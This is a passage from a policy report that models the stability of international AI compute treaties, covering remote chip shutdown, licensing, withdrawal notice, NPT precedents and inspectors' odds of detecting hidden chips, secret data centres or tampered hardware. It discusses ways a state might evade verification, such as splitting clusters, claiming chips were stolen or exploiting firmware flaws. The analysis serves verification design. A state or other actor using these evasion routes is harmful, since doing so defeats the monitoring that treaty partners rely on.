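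They compare this to "mutual assured AI malfunction", Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's 2025 idea that the threat of sabotage deters any state from bidding for dominance in AI. Withholding a licence would have a similar effect without a cyberattack or an air strike. A narrower veto could cover only new kinds of training at the frontier, or much larger deployments of existing models, but it would be harder to build.

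For a lagging state this is a good reason to remain a member, since it gains influence over a race it would otherwise be losing. The leader, however, would be giving up a large advantage, and Aarne and Petrie expect it to prefer a more limited promise not to threaten other countries' security, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. So the veto that keeps the lagging state in the agreement could make the leader more inclined to leave.

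The veto would be less frightening if it didn't reach everyday services. Aarne and Petrie suggest separating chips used for AI research from those that run finished systems. A state could then stop its rival's research while the chips running banks and hospitals kept performing a fixed set of permitted tasks. They warn that this fallback would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

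### How much temptation an agreement can withstand

In the two-player model that Aarne and Petrie use, cheating is worth *U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(*W*|*D*). The terms are the value of winning the race, the chance that the race avoids disaster, and the chance that the first side to cheat wins it. Cooperation is worth 1, so it is stable when this product is less than 1. Once one side detects a violation, both race without limits.

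In the paper's main example, *U*(*W*) is 1.5 and *P*(doom) is 0.1, so a race that the cheating state was certain to win would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. The tipping point is 1/1.35, or 74 per cent, so a government would need to think it was nearly three times as likely to win as to lose.

The 10 per cent is probably the safer of the two assumptions. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. That estimate allowed for the possibility that countries would cooperate, so Aarne and Petrie reason that the risk in an uncontrolled race must be higher.

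The value of winning is much harder to estimate. If governments valued territory and other resources in proportion to how much they got, *U*(*W*) would be between 2 and 10. If they cared mostly about keeping what they have, it would be close to 1. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. Raising it to 2 would lower the tipping point from 0.74 to 1/(2 × 0.9), or 0.56. A state would then need only slightly better than even odds, which a short head start might give it.

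The next table gives the tipping point for several combinations. Cooperation is stable if the first side to cheat has a lower chance of winning than the figure shown.

| Value of winning, *U*(*W*) | *P*(doom) = 5% | *P*(doom) = 10% | *P*(doom) = one in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

If the figure is below 0.5, racing is worthwhile even without a head start. A government that valued winning at 3 would therefore comply only if it thought the chance of disaster was at least one in three.

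When *P*(doom) is high enough, cheating isn't worthwhile even for a state that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give the condition as *P*(doom) > 1/*U*(*W*), which appears to be a slip. Setting *P*(*W*|*D*) to 1 in their inequality gives *U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) < 1, or *P*(doom) > 1 − 1/*U*(*W*). The two expressions agree only when *U*(*W*) is 2.

If winning is worth 1.5, the correct threshold is one third, but the printed one is two thirds, which makes agreements look less stable than they are. The error is more serious when winning is worth more than 2. If winning is worth 4 and the chance of disaster is 30 per cent, the printed condition classes cooperation as stable. But a state sure of winning would expect 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 from cheating, nearly three times the value of cooperation. The error does not affect the 0.74 figure, which comes from the inequality itself.

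Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the condition is unrealistic. A state certain of victory could give up some of its lead to develop AI more carefully, which would lower the risk until cheating was worthwhile again.

Treating defeat as equal to catastrophe also makes cooperation look too stable. Most governments would presumably rather see a rival dominate the world than see humanity go extinct. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the tipping point in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68.

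A government deciding whether to join faces much the same calculation, except that one side may already be ahead. Aarne and Petrie say that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race might join, given plausible values. With the values in their main example, that state would slightly prefer to race, because racing would be worth 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, against 1 for cooperation. It would join if it put the chance of disaster above about 17 per cent, or if the other side offered concessions worth 8 per cent of the value of cooperating.

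Remote shutdown would change *P*(*W*|*D*) in this calculation. If the other side could shut down a cheating state's chips once it discovered the violation, the cheating state would have to free or replace them unnoticed before it could win. Its chance of winning would be the chance of doing this unnoticed multiplied by the chance of winning afterwards. Even if it were certain to win once its chips were safe, a 26 per cent chance of detection before then would be enough to keep it in the agreement in the main example, or 44 per cent if winning were worth 2.

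This is a strong point in favour of the switch, because even modest detection can deter a government that is fairly content. But the same level of detection could be far too low to make a discontented government leave openly rather than cheat secretly, which took a 60 per cent chance of detection in the three-option model's basic example. A switch could keep most members in the agreement and still push the few that would have left into cheating secretly.

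### When only one state escapes the rules

Aarne and Petrie concede that the weak point of a ruleset is that it still binds the victim after one state has secretly escaped. In a verification-based agreement, the victim can respond as soon as it discovers the violation, so the cheating state's chance of winning stays close to 0.5.

With the values from the main example, a state with a 55 per cent chance of winning by cheating would have an expected payoff of 0.74, and would do better to comply. If obeying the ruleset delayed the victim's response and raised that chance to 80 per cent, the expected payoff would rise to 1.08, and cheating would become better than complying.

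The size of the advantage depends on how the state disables remote shutdown. If engineers had to open and alter each chip by hand, the work would be slow and probably limited to a small part of the state's computing. A flaw in the chips' software might let the state disable shutdown on a very large number of them almost at once. Aarne and Petrie find it difficult to rule out such a flaw and judge that verification-based agreements would probably be more stable overall.

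They allow one exception. If a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules briefly, before anyone responded, chips that blocked violations from the start would be safer. With near-real-time verification, the state might have only hours, and in 2025 they did not find it particularly plausible that a state could gain such an advantage that quickly. AI has since become much more capable, so the exception deserves more weight now.

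A ruleset thus stops a government from leaving quickly in the open, but may still let it leave quickly in secret. Giving notice and building new chips might take years, which would give the other members time to react. If the government's engineers had found a serious flaw, it could free its existing chips much sooner.

### Adding open withdrawal to the model

Aarne and Petrie's model leaves out open withdrawal, so it cannot show whether a shutdown switch would lead a state to cheat when it would otherwise have given notice. Testing this would require adding open withdrawal to the model as a third choice.

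Suppose a state gives notice, the agreement collapses, and the two sides race from a level start. The state that left has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so with the values from the main example, leaving openly is worth 1.35 × 0.5 = 0.675. Cheating is worth more if it brings any head start. Some governments would therefore have a reason to cheat secretly even without a shutdown switch, because giving notice gives up the advantage of surprise.

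That reason may be weak, however. If the other side would detect cheating quickly, leaving the cheat a 55 per cent chance of winning, cheating would be worth 0.74, only about 0.07 more than open withdrawal. Sanctions or a damaged reputation could easily cancel out that advantage. With a penalty of 0.1 for cheating, a government that valued staying at only 0.5 would leave openly.

With a switch in place, the same government might have only a 10 per cent chance of winning after giving notice, which would make open withdrawal worth 0.135. If it had a 60 per cent chance of freeing its chips unnoticed, and then an 80 per cent chance of winning, cheating would be worth 1.35 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.65. Even after subtracting the full penalty of 0.1, cheating would be worth more than staying. The switch would not have kept this government in the agreement, and the other members would have lost the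 warning that open withdrawal gives them.

These probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 60 per cent chance that the government frees its chips unnoticed. If that chance were only 20 per cent, cheating would be worth about 0.22 before any penalty. Staying in the treaty, at 0.5, would then be better than cheating or withdrawing openly, so the switch would keep the government in, as its supporters want.

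## The argument for making open withdrawal safe

If secrecy is advantageous because giving notice is dangerous, the other parties could make notice safer by giving up some of their power to punish a state for leaving. In return, they would keep the months of warning that a withdrawal clause provides. Few people have argued for this in print. Harack, Trager and colleagues probably come closest in *Verification for International AI Governance*, where they remark that letting states leave without adverse consequences might be politically desirable, but would make an agreement less robust to shocks unless something else enforced it.

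Notice would not have to be perfectly safe. In the three-option model, where a government can stay, withdraw openly or prepare covertly, open withdrawal is the better way out when

*s* < *d*(*V* − *v* + *P*) / (*V* − *v*)

Here *s* is the chance that the state would lose its chips by giving notice, and *d* is the chance that the others catch covert preparation. With the basic example's values (*V* = 100, *v* = 20, *P* = 40, *d* = 0.4), the limit on *s* is 0.6, so a government that saw an even chance of losing its chips would still give notice. Notice has to be safer when preparation is easier to hide. If *d* is only 0.1, for example, the limit falls to 0.15.

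### Monitoring without a switch

One way to lower *s* is to have no switch and rely on monitoring alone, as a verification-based agreement does.

Harack and colleagues describe how this could work while the owner keeps control of its hardware. Recording equipment in the data centre makes a sealed fingerprint of the data passing between groups of chips. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if the owner changed the data later. The owner then takes the data to a second data centre in a neutral country, with hardware that both sides have inspected. Software there checks that the data match the fingerprints and that the work obeyed the rules, then deletes the data, so the other side learns only whether the work passed.

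Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. The recording equipment can sit outside the AI chips, so governments would not have to wait for a new generation of chips or persuade chipmakers to reveal their designs.

Aarne and Petrie argue that such agreements can be stable because the victim of cheating can respond quickly. Suppose a state trains a forbidden model for two months before its rival notices. If the rival's chips are unrestricted, it can start a similar project the day it finds out, leaving it about two months behind. If a ruleset still restricted those chips and the rival's engineers needed six months to remove it, the rival would be about eight months behind. Aarne and Petrie add the condition that verification must be enough to deal with the dangers the agreement was meant to address.

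The same quick response makes an open exit easier to tolerate. The other parties could drop their limits as soon as the leaver was free of its own, so they would have less need to cripple it first.

Monitoring also leaves more room for repairing an agreement after a violation. A state caught in a minor breach could accept more intrusive inspections for a while, and Aarne and Petrie think this could work if the breach had not given it much of a lead. They add that finding one secret data centre would make everybody wonder whether there were others. Monitoring is harder to abuse than a switch, since the owner of the chips always knows what it is being asked to prove and can refuse.

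The drawback is that a sudden race could follow if the agreement collapsed while every member's chips were unrestricted. Aarne and Petrie point out that this danger might itself stabilise the agreement. In the main example of their stability model, if the race raised the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 25 per cent, a state would need an 89 per cent chance of winning, rather than 74 per cent, for cheating to be worthwhile.

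That isn't very reassuring, since the governments most likely to leave are those that think the danger is exaggerated. With a year's notice, the remaining members would at least know in advance when the treaty would collapse. They could use the year to negotiate a smaller agreement, but they could also use it to prepare their own training runs for the day the limits ended.

Even without a switch, other states might seize or bomb a withdrawing state's chips. If a government thinks the chance of that is one in five, open withdrawal is worth 84 in the three-option model, compared with 52 for covert preparation in the basic example. That comparison slightly understates the value of cheating, because without a switch a state caught cheating might also keep its chips. If it kept them half the time, cheating would be worth 68, still well below 84. Some governments would cheat anyway for the advantage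 of surprise, but no longer out of fear of a shutdown.

Licences could still help with chips that a government hides and reports missing. Aarne and Petrie suggest refusing operating licences to missing chips, making them useless to whoever has them. Harack and colleagues describe a system in which a state licenses its own chips while the other side watches every licence it issues. Combining the two is this report's own suggestion. Each state would license its own chips, and the others would check only that it issued no licences for chips it had declared lost. The others could not shut down the chips it still declared, so giving notice of withdrawal would carry no risk of a shutdown, while hiding chips would become harder. The check would be difficult to build. Petrie and colleagues note that proving nobody has issued a licence is harder than proving somebody has.

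### Keeping the switch but protecting notice

Governments that want a switch for dealing with cheats could keep it and bar its use against a state merely for giving notice. How much this helps depends on when the state expects to lose its chips. Let *n* be the chance of a shutdown during the notice period, and *x* the chance that a state that gets through the notice period loses its chips on leaving or afterwards. Then

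*s* = 1 − (1 − *n*)(1 − *x*)

If *n* is 0.8 and *x* is 0.5, then *s* is 0.9, as in the basic example. The split is this reference's addition to the model, and its numbers are also invented.

An operating licence that lasted longer than the notice period would reduce *n* to zero for a state that gave notice just after a renewal. No source proposes this as a way to protect states that withdraw. In the example, *s* would fall to 0.5 and open withdrawal would be worth 60, compared with 52 for covert preparation. But if the government were 90 per cent sure of losing its chips on the day it left, *s* would remain 0.9 and the government would still prepare in secret.

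Long licences would also protect cheats. To avoid this, the members could sign twelve one-month licences for a leaver in advance and leave them with a neutral depositary. A state that gave notice would collect one a month for as long as inspectors confirmed that it was keeping to the limits. No member could stop the state's chips by refusing to sign, and a state caught cheating would lose the use of its chips within about a month. This arrangement, also devised for this reference, moves much of the risk to the depositary, because a state that stole all twelve licences could run its chips for a year without anyone being able to stop them.

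The agreement could also limit shutdowns to cases where a breach has been found. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues already contains much of the procedure for this. Under Article XI, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council then orders a challenge inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. Once the council finds a violation, it can require the state to give up AI hardware. Petrie and colleagues likewise give a violation as the reason for refusing to renew a licence. An explicit rule that notice of withdrawal is not evidence of a breach would be new.

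Under such a rule, *n* would be the chance that the others found or invented a breach during the notice period. If *n* were 0.1, *s* would be 0.55 and open withdrawal would be worth 56. How much the rule reassured a government would depend on who held the shutdown authority. If a rival could stop the chips by refusing to sign, it could do so and argue afterward about whether the text allowed it.

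A guaranteed minimum of permitted computing would protect a state even during a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie call this a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. A chip without a valid licence could still do any work in a cluster that was small enough and had a slow enough connection to the outside. In larger clusters, it could do only work that an authority had irrevocably approved in advance, such as running a particular AI model with its safeguards in place. Petrie and colleagues suggest that if the authorities approved most popular models, most of the chips that serve users might need no licence, and only developers would apply for one.

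A permanent permission is hard to get right. Nobody could reliably fix a loophole in the baseline rules later, and an approved model might prove dangerous years after release. A state able to approve its own workloads could undermine the whole ruleset. Scher and colleagues warn that once an AI system can do much of the work of AI research, governments must control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. A list of harmless models could therefore go out of date quickly.

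In the model, the guaranteed minimum raises *v*, the value of being outside the agreement without fully working chips, and leaves *s* unchanged. If *v* rose from 20 to 60, open withdrawal would be worth 64, more than double its value in the basic example. But covert preparation would be worth 68, because a state caught cheating would also keep the minimum. Covert preparation would remain the better choice until the minimum was worth more than 68.

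| Arrangement | *s* | *v* | Open withdrawal | Covert preparation | Secrecy pays if *d* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown at will | 0.90 | 20 | 28 | 52 | 0.60 |
| Licences that outlast notice | 0.50 | 20 | 60 | 52 | 0.33 |
| Shutdown only on a finding of breach | 0.55 | 20 | 56 | 52 | 0.37 |
| Guaranteed minimum | 0.90 | 60 | 64 | 68 | 0.45 |
| Guaranteed minimum and finding of breach | 0.55 | 60 | 78 | 68 | 0.28 |

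All of these arrangements make leaving more attractive. With shutdown at will, a government that valued membership at 65 would stay, because its best way out would be worth 52. With both protections in the last row, it would leave openly, because doing so would be worth 78. The other parties would get more warnings because more governments would withdraw.

Harack and colleagues sketch a physical version of the guaranteed minimum. States would develop AI in large data centres at known locations and run finished systems in mobile containers at secret locations. If a state began to leave the treaty, its development data centres would be open to attack, but most of the computing its armed forces relied on would survive. Both sides would therefore gain less by striking first. The idea assumes that developing new AI shifts power between states but running existing systems does not.

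### Commitments that lapse in public

Petrie and colleagues also propose a scheme that needs no foreign switch. A government would commit its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed time, during which even that government could not lift the rules. Others could verify from the chips that the commitment was in force. Members would promise to renew well before the commitment expired, so a missed renewal would serve as notice of withdrawal.

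Suppose commitments last 18 months and every state renews after six months. A state that skipped a renewal would give the others 12 months' warning. During that time it could not leave, its chips would keep running under the agreed rules, and nobody could shut them down.

But members who had just renewed would remain under the rules for six months after the departing member was free of them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties take turns committing some of their chips, each waiting for the other to do the same before committing more. If each turn covered a tenth of the chips, a state whose partner dropped out at the start would have only a tenth of its computing tied up for the extra six months.

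This design probably preserves warning better than the others, because the notice is automatic and the hardware protects the state that gives it. A government that had secretly found a flaw in its chips could still exploit it to cheat, and other states could still respond to a missed renewal with sanctions or force.

### What nuclear diplomacy offers

Governments faced a similar problem after North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A 2005 statement, reproduced in Scoop's *NPT Article X*, argued that a state that leaves the treaty should not keep the benefits it gained as a member. Under its proposal, countries that supplied nuclear equipment would reserve the right to halt its use or get it back, and the UN Security Council could order its return.

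The Security Council addressed parts of this in Resolution 1887 in 2009. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit* describes the main provisions, which would affect openness in different ways. Under one, a state that withdraws remains responsible for violations it committed while it was a member. This is good for openness because it doesn't penalize an honest leaver and it prevents a cheat from escaping blame by giving notice. In the model, it keeps *P* in place without raising *s*.

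The resolution also urged suppliers to insist that inspections of imported equipment continue even if the buyer ends its agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. A country that left the treaty would then keep its reactor under inspection. For AI, the equivalent would be to let a country that leaves keep its imported chips on condition that monitoring continues. A government that planned no forbidden use would lose little by accepting this.

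The right to reclaim, by contrast, would let suppliers demand their exports back, along with any plutonium or enriched uranium the buyer had produced with them. A state that expected this would have a reason to build its own equipment, or to hide some material, before giving notice. According to the White House, the resolution's new provisions were meant to deter withdrawal, so any effect they had in making it more open would be coincidental.

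They have had little chance to do either. Ford points out that the nonbinding resolution only "encouraged" suppliers to reclaim material and "urged" them to make inspections permanent. Ford also calls it the only action taken on governments' proposals.

Duties that survive withdrawal could cover little in North Korea's case. When a country leaves the NPT, the broad inspection agreement it signed as a member lapses, though older agreements covering particular imports can come back into force. North Korea's older agreement, from 1977, covered two research facilities, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002).

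The Security Council was slow to impose anything more. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*, China blocked the Council from requiring North Korea to keep complying while it considered the country's grounds for leaving. In October 2006 the Council did order North Korea to act as though the treaty still applied to it, in a resolution that Hiroshima for Peace quotes. The Council later demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, according to the *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*. Meanwhile, NPT members could not agree on whether North Korea had left. At their conferences, Ford writes, officials kept the country's name plate behind the chair's desk instead of displaying it or throwing it away.

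None of this can have made North Korea more open in 2003, since most of it came later and North Korea was already violating the treaty when it gave notice. The inspections had more effect. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that they exposed the violations and made an international response legitimate, although the treaty could not prevent the withdrawal. This partly supports relying on monitoring, but it is a single case, and North Korea still got its weapons.

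### Safe notice without a safe exit

For an agreement like the MIRI draft, protecting notice of withdrawal is not enough, because a state that left with its chips could start building superintelligence at once. Scher and colleagues concede that letting AI chips exist might make the "breakout time" too short for others to intervene. They write that if the world had dismantled its AI chips and chip factories, a state might need a decade or more to build new ones.

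The draft therefore makes owning chips a privilege of membership. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies on a similar draft treaty, describes the ability to own chips without provoking other states as an incentive to join. A state that could leave and keep its chips would have that privilege without accepting the treaty's limits. Even with perfect protection during the notice period, therefore, *x* and *s* would both be close to 1, and open withdrawal would be worth about 20. A government set on building superintelligence would gain very little from a protected year.

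A government that mainly wanted better terms could gain a lot from being able to give notice safely. Suppose it values membership at 40, or 80 with concessions, and thinks giving notice has an even chance of winning them. If the talks fail, it can take back its notice and stay. With its chips safe in the meantime, notice is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60, compared with 52 for covert preparation. Notice is the better choice if the chance of concessions is above 30 per cent. If notice led to a shutdown nine times in ten, it would be worth only 24.

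States sometimes take back their notice of withdrawal. North Korea first announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the decision on 11 June, according to the UK Parliament's *North Korea*. The MIRI draft would make such a reversal harder because a withdrawing state has to export or destroy its chip clusters during the 12-month notice period, so it would have fewer left each month if it decided to stay. Members could instead seal the clusters under inspection and remove them only at the end, so that the state could still change its mind. They would have to accept that some governments would give notice just to extract concessions, and that a state might break the seals in the last week.

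Agreements with narrower aims could make it safe to leave as well as to give notice. Scher and colleagues suggest a path towards their draft that begins with steps of this kind. The United States and China would warn each other of very large training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and data centres. A state that left such an arrangement would keep all its chips. The other side would lose information, but it would know about the loss and could resume whatever it had given up.

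The choice between these kinds of agreement depends on how much harm one state could do alone before the others responded. If a state that leaves would need years to do something irreversible, its rivals can let it keep its chips while they prepare during the notice period. If it would need only a few months, letting it keep them is too risky, and its rivals have to rely on catching covert preparation instead.

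The answer may also change while an agreement is in force. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. A narrow agreement that left research alone would not slow this. After three years, 10,000 chips could do what had taken 270,000 when the agreement was signed, so members that had promised a safe exit might want to take back that promise. A government that expected this would have a reason to leave early, while it could still keep its chips.

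## Whether a state could replace or free its chips unnoticed

A government deciding whether to give notice or prepare in secret has to estimate *d*, the chance that the other parties detect secret preparation. In the basic example, secrecy stops being the better choice once *d* passes 60 per cent. Nobody has measured *d* directly, but there is evidence on how well outsiders can count chips, find data centres and inspect hardware.

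The others also have to discover the preparation early enough. A shutdown no longer hurts the state much if they learn of a secret data centre only once it is running everything the state cares about, or of a broken control only once the state has exploited it. So *d* covers discovery during the preparation, and a state that prepares quickly gives the others less time to discover it.

### Chips that nobody has counted

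A state could replace its controlled chips with chips made before the controls existed, chips diverted from its declared data centres, or newly manufactured ones. The older chips are probably the biggest worry for an agreement signed in the next few years, because so many exist.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, tried to locate the world's AI chips by searching public documents for large data centres, then confirming the details with permits, company papers and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI found the buildings that house only 15 per cent, or about 3 million. It linked many more, 15.7 million (78 per cent), to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

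Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of that remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. It is probably a good limit for a criminal gang or a rogue company, but a weaker one for a government. Knowing which company owns a chip doesn't reveal where the chip is, and Aarne and Petrie point out that governments may be able to make companies under their jurisdiction falsify records. Some of the 15.7 million traced chips could therefore end up in a secret state project too.

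An inspectorate would have much better information than Epoch AI. Under Article V of the MIRI draft, each party has 120 days to find all its covered clusters, move them into declared buildings and register every chip, with serial numbers where they exist. It must update the register at least every 90 days, and before moving any chips it must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working until the inspectorate certifies their destruction, so a state can't simply write off a few thousand as scrap.

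Aarne and Petrie expect a census like this to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips. They also think it would be very hard to prove that no government had a secret data centre. A member of the MIRI draft team has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go uncounted, while stressing that nobody knows.

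Even the low end of that guess is a lot of computing by the draft's standards. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the draft's limit on training runs. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would reach it in a little over a day. A state that only wanted to train one forbidden model could do it with a small reserve. Keeping a country's banks, hospitals and armed forces running through a shutdown would probably take far more chips.

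Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts only a few years, so chips that a government hid in reserve when it signed the treaty might be failing by the time it wanted to leave. Better training methods would partly make up for this by getting more out of each chip, which is one reason the draft restricts research as well as hardware.

### New production

Making new chips in secret would be much harder than hiding existing ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and that this will probably remain true for some years. Even if less advanced chips became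 good enough, a factory making them would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

China is the important exception because it already has a domestic chip industry and would not need to build one in secret. In September, Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, announced that the training version of its Ascend 960 would arrive three quarters early, and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The company wants its chips to run every AI model (The Irish Times, 2026, *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips*). If it succeeds, moving a country's AI off foreign chips will become much easier.

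*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon are on course to dominate China's market for AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who suggest that domestic chips will supply 90 per cent of the Chinese market. These market shares can rise simply because Nvidia sells less, so they don't show how many chips China makes, which an inspector would need to know. Huawei's chip shortage is more informative, because a secret project would currently have to take chips from waiting customers. But the shortage may end before anyone signs an agreement.

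Article VI of the MIRI draft would require monitoring of factories like these, starting with the fabrication of memory and processors and following each chip through testing, packaging, sale and installation. Any factory that the inspectorate could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap annual output, leaving enough to replace ageing chips and expand modestly.

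The draft is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips. Sales of chips between parties have a presumption of approval, but every transfer of equipment, even within one country, needs the Council's consensus. Scher and colleagues explain that chips wear out in a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many more.

Under these rules, a state with its own industry could still leave gradually by openly making uncontrolled chips, but it would struggle to make them in secret. Chips made before the agreement are a bigger problem. Inspectors can count chips made after they arrive, but they would have to reconstruct earlier output from the records of factories that the state may control. If a country had already made a million AI chips and inspectors could establish the total only to within 5 per cent, they could not tell whether 50,000 chips were hidden or had never existed.

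### Finding the building

Hidden chips still need a building, electricity and cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and might cover only 2,000 square metres, so it needs far more cooling equipment than other buildings of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can find most sites this large if nobody is trying to hide them. In one test they cite, a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

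The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building, and there are many more small sites to check. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at between 335 and 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100-equivalents. If a method wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent data centres, inspectors would have at most about 13 false leads at the higher threshold and 100 to 300 at the lower one. The real error rate could be much higher. Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training.

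Deliberate concealment makes all of this less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Scher and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic and think intelligence services can probably find sites down to about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

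The figure of 10,000 is less certain than its frequent use suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that theirs rests on a single piece of open research, which shows that detection is possible at that size but not where it stops being possible. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also say little about how far a determined state could go to hide a site, and they don't consider how the United States and China would check that each was enforcing the rules at home. Those are the two most important gaps for assessing covert preparation by a government.

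A state could also divide its chips among many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips. They expect the sites could eventually train a model together, and that a government would accept an extra cost of, say, 30 per cent. They therefore recommend watching the chips more than the buildings. Fewer than 20 factories matter for AI chips, whereas most data centres do no AI work.

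But each extra site is another that inspectors could find. If each of the 20 had a 5 per cent chance of discovery, independent of the others, the chance that inspectors found at least one would be 64 per cent. At 2 per cent each, it would be 33 per cent. So whether dividing the chips helps the state depends on how much harder each small site is to find than one large one. Inspectors who found one site would also have a good chance of tracing its staff and suppliers to the rest.

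People may be easier to find than buildings. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to watch for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes and for companies that look like fronts. The MIRI draft protects whistleblowers and lets parties demand challenge inspections. A handful of officials could keep a secret store of unused chips, but a working data centre needs engineers, and the longer it runs, the more people know about it. A 10 per cent chance of exposure each year would mean a 41 per cent chance over five years.

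### Missing chips

Suppose inspectors count 500,000 chips in a country one year and 495,000 the next. The government says thieves took the other 5,000. It may be telling the truth, or it may have moved them to a secret data centre, and the count alone can't show which. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem".

The excuse is believable only if honest countries lose some chips too. Aarne and Petrie note that if the normal rate of loss were close to zero, any large loss would look suspicious. The draft's rules on transfers and scrap should lower that rate, but probably not to zero. In a country with 500,000 chips, losing even 1 per cent a year would be enough to fill one of the hidden clusters that Scher and Thiergart describe.

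Remote shutdown helps here because the other parties can refuse to renew licences for the 5,000 missing chips while renewing the rest. If licences last three months, the missing chips can run for at most three more months.

An honest government loses nothing from the refusal, because it has already lost the chips, and it can show good faith by requesting the refusal. A dishonest government would no longer have a reason to divert chips. In either case, other states don't have to decide whether to believe the government. If the switch is used only in this way, it makes secret preparation harder without making it more dangerous to give notice of withdrawal.

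The remedy depends on somebody noticing the loss, because a government that reported nothing would keep getting licences for chips that had left the building. Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. If 1 per cent of the registered chips are gone and inspectors ask to see 300 chosen at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one that the government can't produce.

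Refusing a licence does not stop older chips that never needed one. It also works only if the controls withstand whatever the state does to the hardware in a place that no inspector visits.

### Freeing chips from control

Current hardware protections can't be trusted against a state that physically holds the chips, so for now an agreement would have to rely on people visiting data centres. MIRI thinks these visits could begin almost immediately.

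Better chips would help, but Ansari argues that governments should not wait for hardware that nobody can break. The more realistic standard is hardware that shows signs of tampering, combined with inspectors who look for those signs. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals and cameras this way at nuclear sites. A state might then still free some chips, but it could not count on doing so unnoticed.

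Aarne and Petrie give a useful calculation for this. They propose extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices before they leave the factory, at a rate of perhaps 1 in 1,000. If *n* devices have been altered and inspectors sample a fraction *p* of the total, the chance that at least one altered device is in the sample is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1,000 devices have been altered and the sampling rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of sampling at least one altered device is 63 per cent. The paper's footnote mistakenly describes the formula as giving the chance that none is sampled. The same arithmetic applies to random inspections of chips already in data centres, which the paper also recommends.

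However, inspectors could sample an altered chip and fail to recognise it. The most thorough examinations are expensive, and Aarne and Petrie suggest doing some of them on only part of the sample. The next table shows how the result changes if the test misses half the altered chips, or if inspectors draw a new sample each quarter.

| Altered chips | One round, test always works | One round, test works half the time | Four rounds, test always works |
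|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 92% | Over 99% |

In a country with 500,000 chips, inspectors would examine 500 in each round. Even with an imperfect test, this modest effort would have a good chance of catching any alteration large enough to matter. Aarne and Petrie would add cameras in the data centres and a log on each device of when it was switched off, so that inspectors could ask about unexplained gaps. A state that had to alter its chips one at a time would therefore run a large risk of being caught.

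Sampling gives no protection against a software flaw that a government has found but not yet used, because every chip in the sample would still work properly. Other governments would have to learn of the flaw from a spy or a defector, or find it themselves.

A government can't count on finding a flaw in the shutdown mechanism, and if outside researchers also found one it was saving for its exit, the next update could fix it. But the government may search even if the odds of success are low, because searching costs little compared with building a data centre, and if it finds nothing it can still stay in the agreement or give notice of withdrawal.

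### A rough range for *d*

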